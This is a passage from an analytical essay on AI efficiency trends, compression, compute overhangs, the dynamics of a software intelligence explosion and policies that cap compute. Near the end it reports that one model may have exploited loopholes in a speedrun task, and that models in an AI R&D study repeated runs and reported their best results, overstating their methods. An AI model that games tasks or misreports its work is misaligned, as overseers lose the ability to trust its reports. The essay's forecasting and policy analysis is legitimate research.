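f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If 1 − α/β were 0.2, every hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the saving by 2.5, without anyone inventing anything.

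Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, which takes more compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, the saving was 352 times. Another change that mattered more at scale came in 2022, when researchers corrected the recipe that Kaplan and colleagues had published two years earlier, which gave large models too little text. This correction saved another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the savings come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

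The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

The 2023 figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated over roughly five orders of magnitude of compute from transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the exponents would change them a lot. But the finding that most individual improvements are small doesn't depend on the extrapolation, and *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports something similar. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed for a model with 165 million parameters by a factor of 3.5, while the largest historical advances reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only when a lot of compute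 was used.

### How much comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test training data, which may matter more than the components they did test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text.

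*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares the training costs of two models with similar ability. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, cost $73, about 600 times less. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of roughly 6, which leaves a factor of about 100. Byrnes guesses that this is the product of a factor of 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from better use of the chips.

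| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | Performance on two text collections |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.9× | Scores on easy benchmarks, small models |
| Nanochat and GPT-2, without hardware gains | 2019–2026 | 1.9× | Score on reasoning and knowledge tests |

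The last two rows are annual averages calculated from the totals. They are similar, but both are for small models, and neither covers the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress.

### The price of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of using models. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives the price of the whole test, so a model with cheap tokens doesn't look cheap if it writes ten times as many of them. They then fitted

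log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × t

where the score is on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and β₂ shows how fast the price changes for a given score. The main fits leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score.

Competition can lower prices without any technical progress, so they also looked at open-weight models alone. Anyone can host these, which should keep prices close to cost. Finally, they divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% intervals. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems.

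| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Practice versions of AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

The threefold figure depends on which models are included. With every open-weight model included, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA Diamond score didn't fall, and the price of a given AIME score fell by a factor of 1.9. The researchers suggest that developers built many of the extra models for other goals, such as speed. A buyer who always picks the best deal has seen roughly the threefold fall, but the typical new model hasn't lowered the price that much.

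By contrast, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several estimates of efficiency, takes the training and running rates to agree because they are close. One reason to doubt this is that a developer who wants the most from a training budget increases parameters and tokens together, so training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 2.8-fold fall in training compute would then shrink the model, and the cost of running it, by a factor of only √2.8, or about 1.7. Something else must account for the rest of the threefold fall in running cost.

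A fixed level of ability may be getting cheaper partly because developers train small models for longer to save on inference. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

### Does distillation explain the fall?

Byrnes argues that the main cause is distillation, and sorts progress into five kinds:

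| Kind of progress | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|
| Core learning methods | The transformer, then probably less than 10× in training since 2018 |
| Methods for handling long texts | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimizations for particular hardware and setups | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data, including distillation | The main reason running costs fall threefold a year |
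| Reinforcement learning, tools and similar changes | Important, but not really gains in efficiency |

Optimizations have a ceiling because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a weight can't take up less than one bit. Much of the work also only recovers efficiency lost in moving to new hardware. If a larger cluster cuts the share of time its chips spend computing from 60% to 40%, and engineers restore it to 60%, their 1.5-fold improvement only returns efficiency to where it started. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counted such improvements when he guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year.

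The same limit applies to most of the savings in earlier sections. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts costs by at most a factor of four, which matches about 15 months of progress if prices fall threefold a year. Deleting half the weights matches about eight months. A developer can do each of these only once for a given model, so neither could sustain the trend for long.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that distillation is also a one-time gain. Small models suddenly improve when developers first adopt it, but after that, each new small model should improve only as much as the large model it learns from.

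Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distills Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distills the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two distilled models might score the same, because the second model's better teacher would make up for its smaller size. The commenter accepted that distillation into a model of fixed size could work this way.

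The gap between teacher and student can stay constant while the cost of a fixed level of ability falls. Suppose teachers gain 10 points a year on some test, and halving a student's size lowers its score by 5 points. A student of any given size stays the same number of points behind its teacher, so the smallest student that reaches a fixed score shrinks fourfold every year. Distillation passes the teachers' progress on to small models, so the cost would stop falling if the teachers stopped improving.

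In data that Epoch AI compiled, the 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. Four months later, an 8-billion-parameter student of an updated R1 scored 61%, and the two students tied at 74% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The later student got nearly the same scores at a quarter of the size, but it also started from a newer Qwen model, so its teacher can't account for the whole improvement.

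This process should slow as students approach the smallest size that can hold an ability, and very strong teachers can be harder to learn from. Prices are consistent with the expected slowdown. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The paper mentions distillation and mixtures of experts as possible reasons.

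Byrnes is probably right that distillation can keep lowering costs. The claim that it explains most of the threefold fall is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has separated the effect of distillation from the effects of longer training, mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning. Byrnes also admits to having no experience training language models.

### From the frontier to one graphics card

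Another way to measure the trend is to ask how long it takes before a person can run frontier-level ability at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The smaller models trailed by 6 to 12 months:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
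| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, based on users' preferences | 12.4 months |

These figures already include the effect of quantization. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights, which let a card with 32 GB of memory hold about 40 billion parameters plus working data. At 16 bits, the same space would hold about 11 billion.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The lag is longest on the one measure that relies on users' judgments instead of fixed questions, which is some evidence for this.

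Epoch AI hadn't published a newer figure for consumer cards by late November 2026. Its 2026 estimates cover open-weight models of any size. In May, it found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, and in October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The largest open models need far more memory than a gaming card has (Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 TB even at 4 bits), so we can infer little from these shorter lags about what people can run at home.

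### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, publishes the company's record of pretraining loss and argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

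In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. Two straight lines with a break in February 2026 fit the data best. Before the break, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterward by about 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast.

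Compression is an unlikely explanation. Pruning a trained model or rounding its weights normally raises its loss. Distillation can lower a small model's loss, but the small model rarely beats the model it learns from, so distillation isn't an obvious way to set new records. Training at lower precision lets the same chips do more work, but when Thinking Machines Lab moved its expert layers to 4 bits, pretraining took only about 8% less time. Compression could still have helped indirectly, by freeing chips for training or making it cheaper to generate training text. The loss figures alone don't show whether it did.

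LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a simpler account in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of research at once. The company could next apply the computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, the break is partly one company catching up late, and its slope is a poor guide to how fast efficiency will improve from here. By contrast, a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to better compute efficiency.

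Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture everything that makes ability cheaper. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it isn't affected by reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose about half as fast as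 they did at the open-weight frontier.

If a faster fall in loss at the frontier produces better teacher models, running costs could also fall faster. The price data in *The Price of Progress* end in November 2025, three months before the break.

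## Does removable capacity make a sudden jump in capability likely?

Removable capacity probably won't cause a sudden jump in capability on its own. For demanding abilities, pruning and quantization usually save less than a factor of ten, and developers already apply much of that saving before release. The easiest way to use the saving is also just to run more copies of the same model. A stronger argument for a jump is that those copies could do AI research and find further savings at an increasing rate. It is not known whether that could continue for long without more hardware.

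### The argument in four premises

The argument from removable capacity to a fast takeoff needs four premises:

1. The most capable models contain a lot of removable capacity.
2. Their developers haven't already removed it.
3. Someone can remove it quickly, within days or months.
4. The freed computation makes AI more capable, and doesn't only increase the number of copies.

The existence of removable capacity is the best supported of these claims, though the amounts are modest. The important question for takeoff is whether a compressed model can still do long, difficult research. Pruned mixture-of-experts models have had mixed results on coding, and there is little other evidence.

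The assumption that developers haven't removed this capacity is becoming less accurate. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 already store most of their weights at about 4 bits. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes other savings that were in use by July. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote low-level programs that run on the chips, and this and related work cut the cost of serving users by 20%. The model also improved a small draft model that proposes several tokens at once for the large model to check, which made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these gains are independent, they combine to improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.44, which equals four months of progress at a rate of threefold a year.

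Developers are also short of chips, so they have a strong reason to look for savings. Albergotti reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (April 2026) that several leading labs feared they had bought too little compute. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes demand growing so much faster than supply that rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips were rising sharply. Some savings will still go unused for a while. Qwen3.8 was released at 16 bits, and developers have done less to find savings in a newly trained model than in one that has been in service for months.

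### What a fourfold saving would buy

Suppose an engineer cuts a model's computation per token to a quarter without loss of ability. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, this cut equals log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years of progress, or about 15 months. A hundredfold cut would equal 4.2 years.

Take a cluster that can run 1,000 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, each using 10,000 tokens per task. With the saving, the same cluster could do any one of the following:

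| Use of the saving | Copies | Tokens per task | Parameters before compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 billion |
| More copies | 4,000 | 10,000 | 100 billion |
| Longer reasoning | 1,000 | 40,000 | 100 billion |
| Larger model | 1,000 | 10,000 | 400 billion |

Running more copies gets more work done but doesn't make any copy better at a hard problem.

Longer reasoning improves answers, with diminishing returns. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts added about 28 points to the competition score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. If every doubling of attempts helped equally, four attempts would add about 9 points. The gain from one long chain of reasoning could be larger or smaller. Attention also takes more computation as the text gets longer, so the computation saved would allow slightly less than four times the length.

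A larger model could improve more kinds of ability, but someone has to train it. Training a model with four times the parameters on four times the text takes 16 times the compute, and making models cheaper to run doesn't provide that compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, so the larger model's loss would be about 13% lower. The improvement would be sudden only if the developer had already trained the larger model and couldn't afford to offer it to users.

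### Why the savings don't multiply

Multiplying the savings from different methods gives a much larger figure. If pruning saves a factor of 2, quantization a factor of 4, and distillation into a model a quarter of the size another factor of 4, the combined saving is a factor of 32, equivalent to more than three years of the trend, though the real saving would be lower.

Once weights are stored at 4 bits, NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity pattern reduces storage by only another quarter. Combining 4-bit weights with the 2:4 pattern therefore reduces storage by a factor of 5.3, less than the factor of 8 expected from multiplying their separate savings.

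The savings in running time overlap as well. If matrix multiplications take half of a model's running time, making them four times as fast makes the whole model 1.6 times as fast. A second method that then doubles their speed raises the overall speedup to only 1.8 times.

The methods also remove some of the same spare capacity. Distillation produces small models that have trained on a lot of text, and such models tolerate less pruning. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, a model a quarter of the size, trained on the same amount of text, loses 1.6 times as much from rounding. Small losses of ability can also add up. Three methods that each lower a test score by two points might together lower it by six, which could be outside the tolerance that each met alone.

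Combining methods is still worthwhile. Jha combined expert pruning with 5-bit storage and made a model 5.4 times smaller, compared with the factor of about 6 predicted by multiplying the two methods' separate savings. But adding such savings to the threefold-a-year trend would be a mistake, because past rounds of quantization and distillation helped produce that trend.

### Many copies at the end of training

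The hardware that trains a model can run a very large number of copies of it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a LessWrong post by the user devrandom, bases its estimate on Meta's Llama 3 70B. Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips, and one H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens per second. At 40 tokens per second for each copy, the cluster could run

(2,000 / 40) × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies

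The post assumes that similar ratios will hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work. If they do, a developer would have about a million such systems on the day training ended.

The usual compute formulas show where this number comes from. Training takes 6ND operations over T seconds, and a copy that writes v tokens per second needs 2Nv operations per second. If chips are equally efficient at both jobs,

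copies = (6ND / T) / (2Nv) = 3D / (Tv)

The model's size N cancels out. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and each copy generates 40 tokens per second, an 11-day training run gives 1.2 million copies, and a 100-day run gives 130,000. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly estimates hundreds of thousands of copies for the leading models of early 2025, each writing about ten words a second, and many millions within a few years.

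So this hardware overhang would exist even if trained networks had no removable capacity. A fourfold compression would turn 130,000 copies into 520,000, which is a much smaller proportional increase than going from a handful of systems to 130,000.

Memory limits could lower these numbers a lot. A commenter on devrandom's post pointed out that every copy needs its own working memory for the text it is processing, even when copies share one set of weights. At 80 GB per chip, the cluster has about 1.6 GB of memory for each of the 1.2 million copies. The commenter imagined a brain-sized model with 100 trillion parameters, where each copy's working memory is 1% of the size of the weights. A million copies would then need around 10 million chips. At one byte per weight, each copy would need 1 TB of working memory, so Meta's cluster could hold fewer than 2,000 copies. Rounding the weights to fewer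 bits wouldn't help much, because most of the memory would be taken up by the copies' working memory, which engineers would have to compress separately.

It is also unclear how much more a million copies can do than one. In devrandom's view, copies would cooperate better than people because they share the same weights, so developers can teach one copy something and pass the update to all the others. Commenters on the post replied that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that groups of language models had so far been little smarter than a single one. Devrandom also notes that many weaker models working together might reach human level first. Each group would need more hardware than a single model, so fewer could run at that point.

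The first systems able to do research may think inefficiently. Forethought gives the example of a system that needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Removable capacity would then matter more, because the number of copies would limit how much research gets done.

### How quickly can anyone find new savings?

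Known compression methods such as SparseGPT can take only hours, so a developer can apply them before releasing a model. They are therefore unlikely to leave a large saving for someone else to discover later, and an unexpected large saving would have to come from a new method.

Making an existing ability cheaper to run may be easier than developing a new one. Engineers can compare every change with the original model and train on its outputs, which isn't possible when no model has the ability yet. Any estimate of how much easier it is remains a guess. Work that would double the efficiency of frontier training might instead cut running costs by a factor of 1.4 to 4.

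AI systems could speed up the search, but public evidence through August 2026 showed little sign of this. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected records of progress on seven optimization problems, including chess engines, data compression and the time needed to train small networks. None of the records showed a clear change in slope, although reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply over the same period. The chess engine Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no acceleration.

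In most of these records, progress came in many small steps. One example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. METR cites an estimate that training time for this kind of model has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon, a training algorithm and one of the contest's deeper contributions, cut the time by 21%. A 700-fold gain would take about 28 improvements of that size, so a sudden jump would require many discoveries at once.

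Efficiency gains can arrive together if a developer saves them up, which is how the LessWrong user gw explains the 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. METR also warns that labs may be finding these gains faster than they disclose them.

AI contributions to public contests have mostly been minor adjustments. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, while Fable, a later model, made larger changes. METR notes that the contest hasn't accepted Fable's record time and that the model may have exploited loopholes in the task.

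Inventing a training method is harder. In October, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models hadn't seen. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and reported the best results, which made their methods look better than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after correcting for this and for slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, didn't fully match the human method either, though they had probably seen it in training.

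This was a single task, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. Compression also suits AI systems better than inventing a training method, because it has a clear target and a quick test. The savings that GPT-5.6 Sol found for OpenAI were of this kind. AI systems could therefore become good at removing capacity before they can advance the frontier alone. If they do, they will probably find savings steadily as models improve, and developers will use each saving as it arrives.

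### A software intelligence explosion

More copies could raise capability indirectly if they do AI research. Their discoveries would reduce the compute each system needs, so the same chips could run more systems, which would make more discoveries. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating without new hardware.

Its toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After enough papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last.

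| | Progress slows | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months for each doubling | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the right-hand column, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Physical limits would stop the real process earlier.

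A single number, the returns parameter r, determines which column applies. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, with twice as many researchers to do it, so

time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and efficiency still rises about 32-fold in ten months. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the whole infinite series of doublings would finish in under three months.

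Forethought relies on estimates from Epoch AI, which compared the growth of software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other problems, the estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures make an explosion plausible, but the range for image recognition includes values above and below 1. The image-recognition estimate also measures the efficiency of training a model, while the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the efficiency of running a model.

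Compression could start such a process but couldn't sustain it. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1 would give four doublings at most, and deleting half the weights would add one more. Many models already ship at 4 bits, which uses up two of those doublings. As each method approaches its limit, further research on it achieves less, and r for that method falls toward zero. Continued acceleration would need a supply of other discoveries, such as better architectures, better data or new abilities.

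### The compute bottleneck

Researchers also need chips for experiments, and extra copies of an AI researcher don't supply them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for each workday of human labor. It also identifies compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

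Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, L is research labor and α is the weight on compute, which Forethought sets at one half. The parameter ρ describes how well labor can replace compute. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are. With K fixed at 1, that maximum is 2^(−1/ρ).

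The table shows the formula's results for a fourfold increase in AI researchers. A fourfold compression could provide that increase if AI did all the research and memory allowed it. Every figure is a multiple of the original speed.

| ρ | 4 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

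A fourfold compression would at most double the speed of research, and the result hardly depends on ρ. The disagreement is about what happens after many such savings. Epoch AI, arguing that an explosion would soon stall, used a figure from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research and gives several reasons:

- Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, so applying it to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation.
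- The estimates cover more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
- Over longer periods, industries reorganize to use whatever they have plenty of, which raises ρ. Fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips.

The last reason is weaker for compression than for other kinds of progress. A better way to prune finished models wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train a model from scratch, so experiments that do this would take as much compute as before. It would reduce the compute needed for experiments that mostly run an existing model, such as evaluations and much of reinforcement learning.

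Forethought argues that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the world's capacity for experiments close to the size of the largest training runs fell, because those runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is its answer to a skeptic who could also object that only experiments of that size are informative and that their number is fixed. It is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but it can't establish a value for ρ.

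Forethought very tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold or more in under a year. Even the optimistic range for ρ leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 1,000 times the labor, research is three times as fast if ρ is 0 as it is if ρ is −0.2.

### Quick ceilings and a new kind of AI

If engineers soon reach the limits of each method, large unused savings are unlikely to accumulate. This seems to favor a gradual takeoff, though Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it also fits a sudden one.

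Byrnes describes two views of machine learning. In the first, people working on a problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. In the second, large gains remain for a long time and take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes favors the first view and thinks the history of language models supports it, apart from a few major changes such as the transformer.

But Byrnes also expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. If the first view is right, the inventors of that AI could go quickly from a crude working version to an efficient one, using chips already built for language models. If the second view is right, early versions would stay expensive for years while researchers improved them, and everyone else would have time to adapt. Byrnes guesses that hardware optimizations could provide a 20-fold gain, which would equal 2.7 years of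 progress at threefold a year.

Two other features of the imagined AI would make the change faster. It would learn without large collections of training data, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for better data. It would also need little compute to train, so they could test new versions quickly.

The argument is coherent, but it depends on an algorithm that nobody has invented, and Byrnes doesn't consider the comparison with language models strong evidence either way. The jump would come from running that algorithm on plentiful hardware, so the number of weights an engineer can delete from a current language model has almost no bearing on how likely the jump is.

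## Do limits on compute let unused efficiency build up?

Limits on compute would probably cause more of a buildup of unused hardware than of unused efficiency. If a government caps the size of training runs but lets research continue, developers can immediately use each efficiency gain in the runs that remain legal, leaving little unused when the cap ends. Chips can still pile up because manufacturers can keep making them. In other industries, catch-up growth after an outside interruption has been rare. Chinese developers under US chip export controls have built efficient models, but developers with better access to chips use many of the same methods.

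The question matters for current proposals to slow AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that AI companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Lifland (2026), their colleague at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He argues for this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

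### Stored hardware and stored software

Suppose a government holds training runs to today's size for five years and everything else carries on as before.

| What grows | Yearly rate | After five years | Released when the cap ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3× | 3.7× | Only as developers buy new chips |
| Compute that developers own | 4× | About 1,000× | Yes, they can switch it to training |
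| Training efficiency | About 3× | About 240× | Mostly in use already, in runs under the cap |
| Compression of finished models | No steady rate | Usually under 10× in total | Mostly in use already, in serving customers |

The first rate comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). The second assumes that developers' total compute keeps doubling every six months, as does the economic model of AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The compute used in training has also grown at that rate since the early 2010s. The rate is probably too high for a world with a cap, since the cap would remove a major reason to buy chips.

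The third rate is disputed, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. If a cap limited training runs to a hundredth of the compute used in today's largest, developers would need about four years to regain today's level of ability at the low rate and just over one year at the high rate. At either rate, they would be using the efficiency gains during the cap.

Compression matters mainly for the last row. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a pause in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The proposal lists continued work on inference efficiency as a pitfall. But a company that got its model to run on a quarter of the compute during the pause could lower its prices or serve more people right away. When the pause ended, the company could move the freed chips to research, where the saving would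 act like extra hardware.

Hardware can also build up while it is in use for other work. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable. If it cut that share to 15% under a cap that was later lifted, it could immediately quadruple its research compute without buying more chips.

Unused software efficiency can build up only if a rule lets people discover new methods but not use them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes such a rule in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the US and China. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could then use all the banned algorithms at once.

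Forethought worries even more about the hardware. Under Plan A, software progress pauses from about 2030, but total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5² = 25 times as fast, taking two weeks instead of a year. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. By the same rule, a fourfold compression would make the explosion only about 2.6 times as fast, if it counted as four times the compute.

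Forethought leans toward the reverse policy, at least at first, of adding no more chips and letting capability rise slowly through better software. That leaves less untapped capability to release if the deal fails, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

### Would a cap lead to better methods?

Some people expect efficiency to improve faster under a cap on compute than without one. They argue that developers whose compute keeps growing look for ways to use the next increase, and neglect methods that would get far more out of a fixed amount. A cap would make them look for those methods. Some of what they found would also work in larger models, so once the cap ended, a given amount of compute would produce more capability than if there had never been a cap.

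Skeptics ask why developers wouldn't pursue such methods even without a cap. A cap would speed up the search only if people who had worked on scaling were about as good at inventing algorithms, research had been short of money, or companies had been passing up progress they could easily have made. Skeptics find all three implausible.

The other side answers that companies prefer modest improvements that will probably work to unlikely ones that could save enormous amounts. It also concedes that the easiest discoveries under a cap would be methods that work only in small models, because developers who expect to scale up have had no use for them. As one example of neglect, it cited numerical precision, which developers had lowered gradually instead of going straight to very few bits. Several developers have since moved to 4 bits with no cap in force, so the skeptics have the stronger argument,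 at least on compression.

A cap on compute wouldn't stop the search for more efficient methods. Barnett listed 36 methods used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments that introduced each one. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. A quarter took almost no compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation.

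Excluding experiments that needed almost no compute, the compute used in these experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median experiment in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP. The true requirements may be higher, because Barnett counted only published experiments and left out failures and later tests at full size. But researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it.

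Methods that people find at small scale may not be the ones that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gain in training efficiency to two changes that help more as compute grows. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise finds that the most important advances depend on compute. Under a cap on compute, the benefit of such methods would stop rising. It would rise again with the first larger training runs, which would look to outsiders like the release of stored-up software improvements, even though the developers had found nothing new.

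### A toy model of a pause that backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* works through how a pause could make a later takeoff faster. It measures everything in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and adds up three sources of ability:

ability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Each source is a fixed pool of possible gains. Takeoff starts when the total reaches 36, and its speed at that point is

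speed = sum over the three pools of (gains remaining × rate of use)

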